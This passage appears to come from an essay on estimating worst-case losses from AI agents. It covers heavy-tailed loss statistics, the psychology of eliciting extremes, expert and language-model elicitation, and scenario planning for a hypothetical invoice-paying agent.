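Suppose instead that losses have an exponential tail, with the same $1,000 minimum and an average of $3,000. The 1-in-100 incident costs $10,200, and incidents beyond it cost $12,200 on average. The average excess is still $2,000 at any higher cut-off, so it shrinks relative to the cut-off as the cut-off rises. For a tail like this, it is sensible to name one bad case and treat anything beyond it as slightly worse.

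Tail indices as low as those in the table do occur. The survey *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates exponents for twelve quantities. Converted to tail indices, they include about 0.8 for deaths in wars relative to population, 1.1 for the wealth of the richest Americans, 1.3 for the populations of American cities and 2.5 for sales of bestselling books. But the survey also reports that skewed data often do not follow a power law. The sizes of forest fires span six orders of magnitude, yet their distribution seems to fall off exponentially among the largest fires, and the survey finds too little support for published claims that the sizes of power cuts follow a power law. Finding out whether losses from AI agents have heavy tails requires evidence about agents.

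### More incidents, larger extremes

How often a company's incidents exceed its 1-in-100 worst case depends on how many incidents it has. With 100 independent incidents a year, it has a 63% chance that at least one will exceed that worst case. With 100,000 a year, it should expect about a thousand to do so.

The largest loss also grows with the number of incidents. The largest of *n* incidents is roughly the size that one incident in *n* exceeds. For a Pareto law with a $1,000 minimum, that is about 1,000 × *n*^(1/α), where α is the tail index. With a tail index of 1.5, a company with 100 incidents should expect its largest to cost around $21,500. With a thousand times as many incidents, the largest would cost around $2.2 million, or 100 times as much. The factor would be 10 with a tail index of 3 and more than 500 with 1.1. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural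 typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) likewise finds that the expected maximum grows very rapidly with the number of observations, even for exponents common in real data.

In the exponential example, multiplying the number of incidents by 1,000 adds about $13,800 to the typical largest loss, whether the company started with 100 incidents or 100,000.

This matters for agents because it is easy to run more of them. If the tail is heavy, the worst loss in a pilot of a few hundred transactions is a poor guide to the worst loss over a few hundred thousand, even though the chance that any one transaction goes wrong is the same. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, so it leaves out common-cause failures.

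### Estimating the tail index from a few losses

All of this depends on the tail index, which deployers don't know. The usual estimate of it has a standard error of about the index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 25 losses and a true index of 1.5, the standard error is 0.3, so an estimate of 1.2 or 1.8 would be unsurprising. An estimate of 1.2 implies that losses beyond the worst case are on average 6 times as large as the worst case, while 1.8 implies 2.25 times. An estimate below 1, which implies an infinite average loss, would not be very surprising either. With 400 losses the standard error is under 0.1, but few companies will have 400 serious agent incidents to study.

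A raw average of recorded losses is no safer. In the example with a tail index of 1.1, the true average loss is $11,000, but a company with 100 incidents has a 37% chance of seeing none beyond the 1-in-100 level. Its recorded losses will then typically average around $3,800, and the company won't be able to tell from its records that this figure is far too low.

Statisticians also have to choose where the tail begins. A high threshold leaves very few losses to analyze, while a low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's distribution. Charpentier and Flachaire warn that real distributions may be strictly Pareto only very far out, perhaps above the 99.9% quantile. The table above applies the Pareto law from $1,000 upward, so it is tidier than any real company's losses would be. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) proposes a correction for systematic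 error in the standard estimate of expected shortfall, also called CVaR. Such a correction can help a bank with years of daily prices much more than a company with a dozen incidents.

The economist William Nordhaus ran into the threshold problem when he studied collapses in national output. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) estimated a tail index of 4.2 from all declines of more than 15% within a decade, but 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, from only those of more than 70%. Other samples gave 2.3 and 3.9. He had thousands of country-periods, but they overlapped, so the true errors were larger than the stated ones.

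Choosing the wrong type of curve can cause an even larger error than choosing the wrong index. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two curves for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He set both to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Chance with a Pareto tail | Chance with a bell curve |
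|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | about 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | about 1 in 3 billion |

The two curves differ by a factor of three at 6°C, which a large set of observations might settle. At 10°C, where there are no observations, the factor is 20,000. Weitzman considered any such curve-fitting "little more than conjectural speculation", but used it to illustrate how the answer can depend on a modelling choice that seems unimportant at the time.

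A deployer with little data can calculate the average loss for each plausible tail index and then average the results, weighted by probability, since calculating one precise index won't make up for the missing data. Suppose it thinks the index is equally likely to be 3 or 1.1. The average loss per incident is $1,500 in the first case and $11,000 in the second, so the expected loss is $6,250. Using the midpoint index of 2.05 would give only about $1,950. Uncertainty about the tail is therefore a reason to expect larger losses, because a heavier tail raises the average loss much more than a lighter one lowers it.

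### Losses with a ceiling

A Pareto law allows losses of any size, but real losses are limited. The invoice agent, for example, can't take more than the $5 million in a full account. If the table's heaviest tail depends on losses that can't happen, the 66% and the factor of 11 could be artefacts of the Pareto law.

These figures are partly artefacts of assuming that losses have no upper limit. If the account holds $5 million, any loss that would have been larger comes to exactly $5 million. With a tail index of 1.1, this ceiling lowers the average loss from $11,000 to $6,700. Incidents beyond the 1-in-100 worst case still account for 44% of expected loss, down from 66%, and their average size falls from 11 times that worst case to 4.5 times. With a tail index of 1.5, the ceiling makes almost no difference, because losses above $5 million contribute so little to expected loss.

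*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) covers the harder case in which the data suggest a tail index below 1. A Pareto law with such an index has an infinite average. The average of any actual set of losses is finite, but it jumps with each new record loss and never settles. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a loss with a ceiling can't have an infinite average. They explain that the data are misleading because, if the ceiling is very high, all the observed losses lie far below it, and in that range a tail with a ceiling looks almost exactly like one without.

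They put the ceiling into the model themselves. They stretch the scale with a logarithm so that the ceiling moves out to infinity, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched losses, and convert the results back to the original scale. This gives what they call a shadow mean, a finite average that includes losses nobody has seen yet. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the same idea to war deaths, which can't exceed the world's population. For wars above one threshold, the shadow standard deviation, which measures how widely death tolls vary, is about three times the one calculated directly from historical data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) does the same for pandemics.

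Heavy tails still matter when losses have a ceiling, because the average loss depends strongly on where the ceiling is. With a tail index of 0.8 and a $1,000 minimum, a ceiling of $5 million gives an average loss of about $23,500 per incident. Raising the ceiling to $50 million increases the average to about $39,500, although no past loss has changed. A deployer would therefore learn more from checking what the agent can access than from studying its incident log further.

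A ceiling on losses can also be higher than it looks. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of reinsurance, where each contract has a maximum claim but one reinsurer may hold many contracts on the same source of risk. The invoice agent's payment cap has the same weakness. Taleb and Cirillo also note that a firm's losses can't exceed its capitalisation. That limits what its shareholders can lose, but an agent that leaks suppliers' bank details could do the suppliers more harm than the firm could pay for.

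### When the past stops being a guide

Extreme-value theory extends the pattern of past losses to larger ones. It assumes that future losses will come from the same process, which is often its weakest assumption. Weitzman gives the example of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice show that levels never rose above 300 parts per million in 800,000 years, but when he wrote, the level was over 390. Although the record was long and unusually accurate, it included nothing like the conditions he wanted to know about.

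Agents change much faster than the atmosphere. A new tool, a higher payment cap or a new model version can replace the process that produced last year's losses, and that change won't appear in the incident log. It is probably best to treat a fitted tail as expired whenever the agent's access or model changes. The deployer can still use the old losses as a rough guide to what kinds of things go wrong, but it shouldn't expect the tail index to carry over.

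### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's objection

An extreme version of the argument about tails is that sometimes no cut-off is far enough out. Weitzman (2009) called this the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

He starts with people who have to use a limited number of observations to estimate how widely future outcomes could vary. If they knew the true spread, they could use a bell curve, which has a thin tail. Since they don't, they have to average over every spread that the observations allow, including some very large ones. The averaged curve looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has a power-law tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number gets rid of it, because disasters are too rare for the data to contain many.

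The second step is to weigh how much a disaster matters. In the standard economic model Weitzman uses, an extra dollar is worth more the poorer people are, and its value rises without limit as they approach having nothing. As disasters get larger, their probability falls like a power of their size, while the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power, even a high one; 2^*s* is larger than *s*^100 for every *s* from 1,000 upward. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits no longer works.

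Weitzman got rid of the infinity by assuming a minimum level below which consumption can't fall. But the answer then depends heavily on where the minimum is, and nobody knows where to put it.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In his 2010 paper he disputed the assumption that having nothing is infinitely bad. If it were, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to see why one should. He also thought that physical evidence could put an upper bound on climate sensitivity, and argued from ice-core data for a bound of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. His figures for economic collapses suggested a tail too thin to trigger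 the theorem at normal levels of risk aversion.

Nordhaus is more convincing than Weitzman on whether the expected loss is infinite. His 12°C bound is a less convincing reply, because Weitzman had already argued that limiting temperature would leave the damage at high temperatures almost as uncertain. Nordhaus's objection also doesn't affect Weitzman's more modest claim that estimating a distribution's spread from limited data fattens its tail.

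The theorem itself isn't a worry for most deployers. Weitzman made an exception for cases where people have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited, or where a risk affects only a small part of what they own. That exception fits an agent with access to one account at a company that could absorb the loss of that account, but it might not cover an agent that controls equipment on which many people's lives depend.

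Nordhaus also proposed a practical test that doesn't require settling any of this. A planner writing building rules for the 100-year earthquake should repeat the analysis for the 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes and see whether the rules change. If they hardly change, the tail is irrelevant to that decision. If they change but eventually settle, he calls it weak tail dominance, and if they never settle, strong tail dominance. In the Pareto example, suppose a deployer sets its cut-off at the 1-in-100, then the 1-in-1,000, then the 1-in-10,000 incident. With a tail index of 3, it will have counted 95%, 99% and 99.8% of its expected loss, and can stop early. With an index of 1.5, the figures are 78%, 90% and 95%, so the tail matters but the calculation settles. With an index below 1 and no ceiling on losses, the calculation would never settle.

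He also pointed out that the dismal theorem doesn't include a decision. A terrible outcome that no available policy could prevent shouldn't affect which policy people choose. But a deployer can often change the tail, so the tail should affect its choice. Suppose the company keeps only $100,000 in the invoice agent's account and requires a person to check the payments before each refill. With a tail index of 1.1, the average loss falls to about $4,700, and incidents beyond the 1-in-100 worst case average only 1.4 times its size. With a tail index of 3, the average loss stays at $1,500. The two average losses now differ by a factor of three, compared with seven when there was no ceiling, so a wrong guess about the tail would do the company less harm.

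## What people answer when they are asked for the worst case

Most deployers have too few losses to fit a curve to, so their figures come from somebody's judgement, as the invoice agent's $20,000 did. Psychologists have tested such judgements since the 1970s and found that people who try to name an extreme usually name one that isn't extreme enough. Some ways of asking make this error worse than others.

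### The worst date for a thesis

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted when they would hand it in, then gave two more dates, one assuming everything went as well as it possibly could and one assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the dates the students actually handed in their theses.

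| | Average days from the call | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| What happened | 55.5 | |

On average, the students took a week longer than their own worst-case estimates. The gap was not statistically significant, so the averages alone are weak evidence that worst-case estimates are too low. The last column is more worrying, because a worst case should hold nearly every time and only 18 of the 37 students finished within theirs.

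The 55.5-day average also leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, when the researchers stopped keeping records. Counting each of them as 240 days, roughly two semesters, raises the average to about 75 days.

The correct literal answer to the pessimistic question is "never". A forum comment, *Assume it gets done but the process is super shitty*, defends the students because "how long will it take" can imply that the thesis does get finished. That reading is fair, and it shows the flaw in the question, which is that people answer it on the unstated assumption that things basically work. The invoice agent's manager likewise assumed that the payment cap holds.

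Asking people to be pessimistic didn't make the forecasts more accurate. The pessimistic dates missed the actual dates by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 days for the best estimates.

In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a task. The students mostly described how they would do the work and seldom mentioned how long similar work had taken before. They tended to blame past delays on one-off outside causes. When the researchers told students to connect their past experience to the forecast, the optimistic bias disappeared. Observers who predicted someone else's finishing time made more use of that person's past, and guessed too late. This suggests getting a second estimate from someone who doesn't run the agent, though that estimate may be too high.

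Psychologists have found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*. The finding seems likely to apply to worst cases for AI agents too, but this is unproven, and a late thesis is quite different from a stolen account balance.

### What a list leaves out

A risk form usually lists some kinds of failure and ends with a row for "other". In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they ran on lists like this. They used a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. One group of students saw six named causes and "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams that left out three of the causes. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category on their diagram.

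| Who saw the shortened diagram | Share they gave to "other" | Share they should have given |
|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The right-hand column is the sum of the shares that people with the full diagram gave to "other" and to the missing causes. People who saw the diagram without those causes gave most of the missing share to the causes still shown. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

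The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which is a little harsh, since the mechanics increased "other" by about 41% of the amount needed and the first group of students by about 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

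In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that the car was less likely to fail. If the same happens with AI agents, people filling in a form that lists only false invoices and duplicate payments will underestimate both "other" and the total. Adding altered contracts to the list fixes only that omission. Since nobody can list everything, whoever reviews the form should probably assume that the figure for "other" is several times too low.

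### Ranges that are too narrow

Another way to measure people's uncertainty is to ask them for a low and a high figure, with a stated chance that the truth lies between them. If that chance is 98%, with 1% left on each side, the high figure is a 1-in-100 value.

Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with many kinds of people and questions, the truth fell outside such ranges 20% to 50% of the time. If half of those misses were on the high side, the truth exceeded people's 1-in-100 values 10% to 25% of the time. Haran, whose dissertation was about reducing this bias, notes that even 90% ranges typically contain the right answer only about half the time.

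An error of this size would matter a lot with a heavy tail. Take the earlier example with a tail index of 1.5 and a $1,000 minimum. A deployer who tries to name the 1-in-100 incident but actually names the 1-in-10 incident will say $4,600 instead of $21,500. Losses beyond the named figure then account for 46% of expected loss instead of 22%. (Many of the experiments asked about fixed facts, such as a population or a date, so the error for incident costs could be larger or smaller.)

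Experts can also give ranges that are too narrow. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation gave way, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. All seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128.

Asking for more certainty doesn't seem to help much. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people gave ranges of about the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence. When people then said how sure they were of their own 90% ranges, the answer could be 50% or less, and the ranges contained the correct value even less often than that. So people didn't firmly believe their ranges, and they seem to have given ones that felt informative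 and ignored the percentage. A risk committee that changes its form from "1 in 100" to "1 in 1,000" may therefore get nearly the same number back.

### Words such as "plausible"

Most worst-case questions use an adjective instead of a percentage. Psychologists have found that different people take "likely" to mean anything from a 50% to a 95% chance. "Realistic", "reasonable" and "plausible" are probably at least as vague, because they also suggest that the answer should be sensible. During the swine flu pandemic, for example, many people mistook the official "reasonable worst case" for a forecast.

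Changing the adjective is unlikely to solve this. Teigen and Jørgensen varied both verbal and numerical levels of confidence in their instructions, and neither had much effect on the ranges. The ranges widened when people were asked to exclude values instead of including them, for instance by giving an "improbable" upper value. Asking separately what the answer was more than and what it was less than also helped. For the invoice agent, that would mean replacing "what could we realistically lose?" with "what loss would be so large that you'd consider it improbable?" This change is easy to make, but even the improved question doesn't produce a probability.

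### Why a vivid story seems likely

The errors described so far make the tail look too small, but vivid scenarios can make it look too large. People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When Slovic and colleagues had people estimate the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States, their subjects thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which actually killed about 11 times as many. Subjects also overestimated tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated diabetes and asthma. Coverage in two American newspapers had much the same bias, though this doesn't prove that it caused the misjudgements.

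Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Suppose a risk workshop considers two events, "the account is emptied" and "a criminal gang hijacks the agent through a poisoned invoice on Christmas Eve and empties the account". The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. But it has a cause, a culprit and a date, and people may well give it a higher probability. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments in the early 1980s, one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. The second group gave higher estimates.

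The same mental shortcut can also limit how large a loss people consider. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, which found that recent floods "set an upward bound to the size of loss" that managers worried about. ERCOT's planners made a similar mistake when they used a spreadsheet that looked back three winters.

A company may therefore end up with a vivid scenario whose estimated probability is too high and whose estimated loss is too small. The two errors could happen to cancel out and give a reasonable expected loss, but that figure would be no use for setting an insurance limit. The company is also likely to give too little attention to both the probability and the cost of undramatic failures, such as an agent that overpays 50 suppliers by a few hundred dollars every month.

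### Three ways to ask

With the made-up loss table for the invoice agent, the three common types of question compare as follows.

| Question | Correct answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst realistic loss in a year? | None, since the question sets no probability | Nobody can check the answer |
| What amount will the loss stay within in 99 years out of 100? | $200,000 | People's ranges are too narrow |
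| What is the chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year? | 3% | People judge very small chances badly |

The evidence favours the last question, which fixes the amount and asks for the probability. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, compared it with fixing the probability and asking for the amount. Fixing the amount gave slightly but consistently more accurate and precise answers and took a little less time, and most participants preferred it.

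Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found a much larger effect in two experiments. People who produced a range were overconfident, as usual, but the overconfidence almost vanished when people instead judged the probability that the same ranges contained the answer.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman proposed in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003) that people treat the few examples they remember as if they represented all cases. Suppose a manager remembers ten incidents and gives the largest loss among them as the 1-in-100 loss. The next incident has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it, about nine times the stated chance. If the manager is instead asked how often incidents cost more than $5,000, and answers with the share of remembered incidents above that amount, the answer will be right on average.

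But being right on average doesn't help much when the event is rare. If the true chance is 1 in 100, about nine managers out of ten will remember no such incident, and they may answer zero. People also tend to be overconfident when they give extreme odds. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Answers given odds of 1,000 to 1 were right only 81% of the time, and those given odds of a million to 1 were right 90% of the time. After a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, another group was still wrong on 17% of the answers to which it gave odds of 50 to 1 or more.

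Fixing the amount is therefore the best of the three for chances of perhaps 5% or more, and probably still the best below that, but the experiments provide little evidence about chances as small as 1 in 1,000. The person who writes the question also has to choose the amounts, and if the largest amount on the form is $100,000, nobody will be asked about $5 million.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the entire range of possible answers into intervals and had people give a probability for every one, so that nobody could skip the extremes. This significantly reduced overconfidence in three experiments. Hu and Simmons, in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, later re-examined whether filling in a full distribution helps, so the question may not be settled. The format also gives deployers a loss table directly.

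A deployer could also keep the old question and widen the range people give. Jon Baron, a psychologist quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction works consistently for people, but thinks some psychological techniques might help a lot. He adds that he doesn't know the literature very well.

### Structured protocols

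An elicitation protocol specifies who gives estimates, in what order, and how the estimates are combined. The oldest well-known protocol is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) describe it in *Scalable Delphi*, experts privately write down estimates with their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. A three-round study typically takes three or four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over several years.

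Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts by asking them extra questions whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. Experts give a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value for each question. The organiser scores them on how closely these percentages match how often the true answers fall below each value, and on how narrow their ranges are, then gives the better scorers more weight. On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about twice. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time will miss about ten times, which a well-calibrated expert would do about once in 140,000 tests. A short test can therefore expose gross overconfidence, but it can't do much to distinguish experts whose 1-in-100 values are right from those whose values are really 1-in-50, because most experts in either group would have no misses in 20 questions.

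Comparisons by Cooke and his collaborators mostly favour the weighted average over a simple one. These researchers have an interest in the result, but they did measure the accuracy of the answers. The main difficulty with the model is finding suitable test questions, because an expert who knows the exact total of last year's duplicate payments may know nothing about hijacked agents.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion instead. The experts write down their own judgements, then a facilitator leads them to agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal view. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one person knew, such as that the payment cap has never been tested. But the outcome depends on the facilitator's skill, and SHELF doesn't weight experts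 by their track record.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a compromise in which people estimate privately, compare answers, discuss the differences, and estimate privately again. The organiser averages the second round. The protocol normally uses a four-step question that asks for a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and how confident the person is that the truth lies within the range. The last step lets people say they are only 60% sure, whereas an ordinary form would fix their confidence at 90%. This fits Teigen and Jørgensen's finding that people have low confidence in their own 90% ranges.

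For a company with one agent, the features these protocols share are likely to matter more than the choice between them. Collecting private estimates before any discussion takes almost no effort and keeps the first number spoken from determining all the others.

### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for teams about to start a project. The leader tells everyone to imagine that the project has already failed badly, and each person spends a few minutes writing down why. The team then reads out the reasons and looks for ways to deal with them. The exercise makes it acceptable to criticise a plan that the boss likes, and it has people imagine failure instead of the success that Buehler's students imagined.

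Researchers have mostly tested the idea by counting the reasons people come up with or measuring how much less confident they become in the plan. Neither shows that people's probabilities become more accurate. The fault-tree experiments suggest that naming more causes should raise an estimate that was too low. But Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example is scientists who brought up remote dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it.

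A pre-mortem is therefore a good way to fill in the missing rows of a risk form, but the team should probably add the numbers on another day. Spending an hour imagining disasters is very poor preparation for judging how likely they are.

### Forecasts of AI progress

An assessment of an AI agent depends partly on what the agent, or an attacker's agent, will be able to do in a year. Forecasts of this have been fairly poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

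Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. He now calls that estimate "woefully off" because OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem at that level was about 2054. Of the five formal forecasts Todd tallies, three fell within his stated ranges and the other two were much too slow.

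Similarly, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at only 5%. A 5% event should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone proves little, but it is a problem that so many of the misses were in the same direction.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the tests it covered. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65%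 of its predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

These forecasts are about what AI can do, not the losses it will cause the companies that use it, and a more capable agent may well make fewer mistakes. They matter most for worst cases that assume something is too hard, such as "an attacker couldn't find that flaw". Averaging more people's forecasts won't help much if they all expect the same slow trend. A deployer is safer writing down any assumption about what AI can't do and checking it every few months.

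### Asking experts and language models about AI risk

Researchers have started to use formal elicitation to estimate the risks of AI. In a 2025 study that Lorenz and Fritz describe, cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that an attacker with an AI model's help would succeed in developing malware, assuming that a given hacking task was the hardest one the model could solve. For comparison, the study set the chance without AI at 25%. It repeated the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which linked test scores to risk. The question is well designed because it specifies the event and the conditions and asks only for a probability.

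The field is still young, though. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They find no consensus on best practice and list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the obstacles.

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the experts with language models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives one model the profiles of several cybersecurity experts and collects an estimate and a rationale for each profile. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' probabilities for a ransomware attack were within 6% of human experts' on average and within 15% at most. But the simulated estimates varied less than the human ones and resembled the more cautious of them, so the method may understate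 the total risk.

Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with language models and checked them on questions with known answers, the scores of various AI agents on three hacking tests. For the two leading models, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The ranges were much less reliable and contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. On one test, the largest error was for an agent that had outperformed every agent the panel had seen. The simulated panels also differed most from human ones on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts, which are much like a question about an agent's worst loss.

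Other tests of language models' ranges have been worse.

| Study | What the models estimated | Stated chance | How often the range held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Rough sizes of unfamiliar quantities | 99% | 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Health, personality and job statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| *CausalDS*, GPT-6 Astra only | Effects of one variable on another in data | 95% | 46% |

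*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models that are now old. Their ranges contained the truth about equally often whether the researchers asked for 90% or 99.8% confidence, much like those of the people in Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments. The researchers suggest that a model behaves as if it drew on a truncated version of its own distribution, with the tails missing. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were more accurate, but that more reasoning effort brought no consistent improvement. Newer models still have the problem. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tested 12 models, 72% of the ranges that missed the truth had roughly the right centre but were too narrow.

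De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters are now about as good as skilled humans at ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander cautions that this may not extend to conditional questions, on which AI did significantly worse in a test about a year earlier. A deployer who asks "If the payment cap fails, how much will we lose?" is asking a conditional question.

A mathematical correction works well for language models, though not for people. In conformal prediction, researchers take questions with known answers, measure how far the truth fell outside the model's ranges, and widen its new ranges to match. Both Epstein's and Hobor's teams got close to the intended coverage this way. The correction assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones, and for a 99% range it needs at least 99 questions with known answers. A company with only a dozen agent incidents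 therefore has no way yet to correct a model's estimate of a 1-in-100 loss, though it could use the model to suggest causes that its staff have missed.

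## Using several scenarios and working backwards from failure

People who try to name a worst case usually pick one that is too mild, and better wording only partly corrects this. Several methods depend less on guessing the right extreme. Planners can write a set of contrasting scenarios, start from a disaster and search for its causes, simulate events that haven't happened yet, or look for a plan that would work in many different futures.

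### How planners build a set of scenarios

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made scenarios a tool of military planning in the 1950s. He wrote step-by-step stories of how a nuclear war might begin and develop, because there was no past nuclear war to learn from. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues adapted the method for the oil company Shell. In some of their scenarios, oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply, so Shell's managers had already discussed such a shock when it came in 1973. Shell's experience is weaker evidence that scenarios work than people who cite it as proof suggest, because companies whose scenarios missed the oil crisis had little reason to publicise them.

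Writing scenarios is only part of the job. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) distinguishes writing them from scenario planning, a much fuller study of what an organisation might face.

*The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (Goodwin and Wright, 2010) describes the usual procedure for building scenarios. Participants in a workshop list what could affect the organisation and group the causally linked items into clusters. They pick the two clusters that are most uncertain and would matter most, and give each cluster two possible outcomes. Combining the outcomes produces four scenarios, and the participants write a story of how the present could lead to each one. They don't estimate probabilities. Any one story is almost certain not to happen exactly as written, but the set should mark out the range of what could happen.

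For the invoice agent, the two uncertainties might be whether the payment cap holds and how soon somebody notices a problem. Suppose an attacker controls the agent, the account starts full, and the agent makes its normal 100 payments a day.

| | Someone notices within an hour | Nobody notices for a working week |
|---|---|---|
| The cap holds | $250,000 | $5 million, or up to $10 million if the company refills the account |
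| The cap fails | $5 million | $5 million plus every refill |

If the cap holds, noticing the attack quickly saves at least $4.75 million. If the cap fails, the attacker can take the whole balance in one payment, so an alert an hour later protects only the refills. The company had to compare scenarios to see that the value of its alerts depends on its cap.

Writing several scenarios takes more work than writing one, but most of the work is in adding detail. A company can write one line for each combination and develop only those that call for a different response.

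### A set with one blind spot

Goodwin and Wright compared scenario planning with statistical forecasting, expert judgement, the Delphi method and prediction markets, and concluded that all five are problematic for anticipating rare events. Scenario planning requires participants to explain how one thing leads to another, which can help them think beyond what has happened before. But participants tend to fill the stories with whatever is in the news, and a detailed story can make them too confident that it will come true.

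Their most telling evidence is a workshop they ran for the mortgage business of a large European bank. The directors chose two clusters, one about whether older borrowers with interest-only mortgages could repay their loans when due, and the other about whether customers would stop using mortgage brokers. The American sub-prime crisis was only months away, but none of the directors showed any awareness of what might cause it. The bank was even considering lending more to sub-prime borrowers.

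All four scenarios reflected the same group's view of what was uncertain, so a fifth from that group would probably not have helped.

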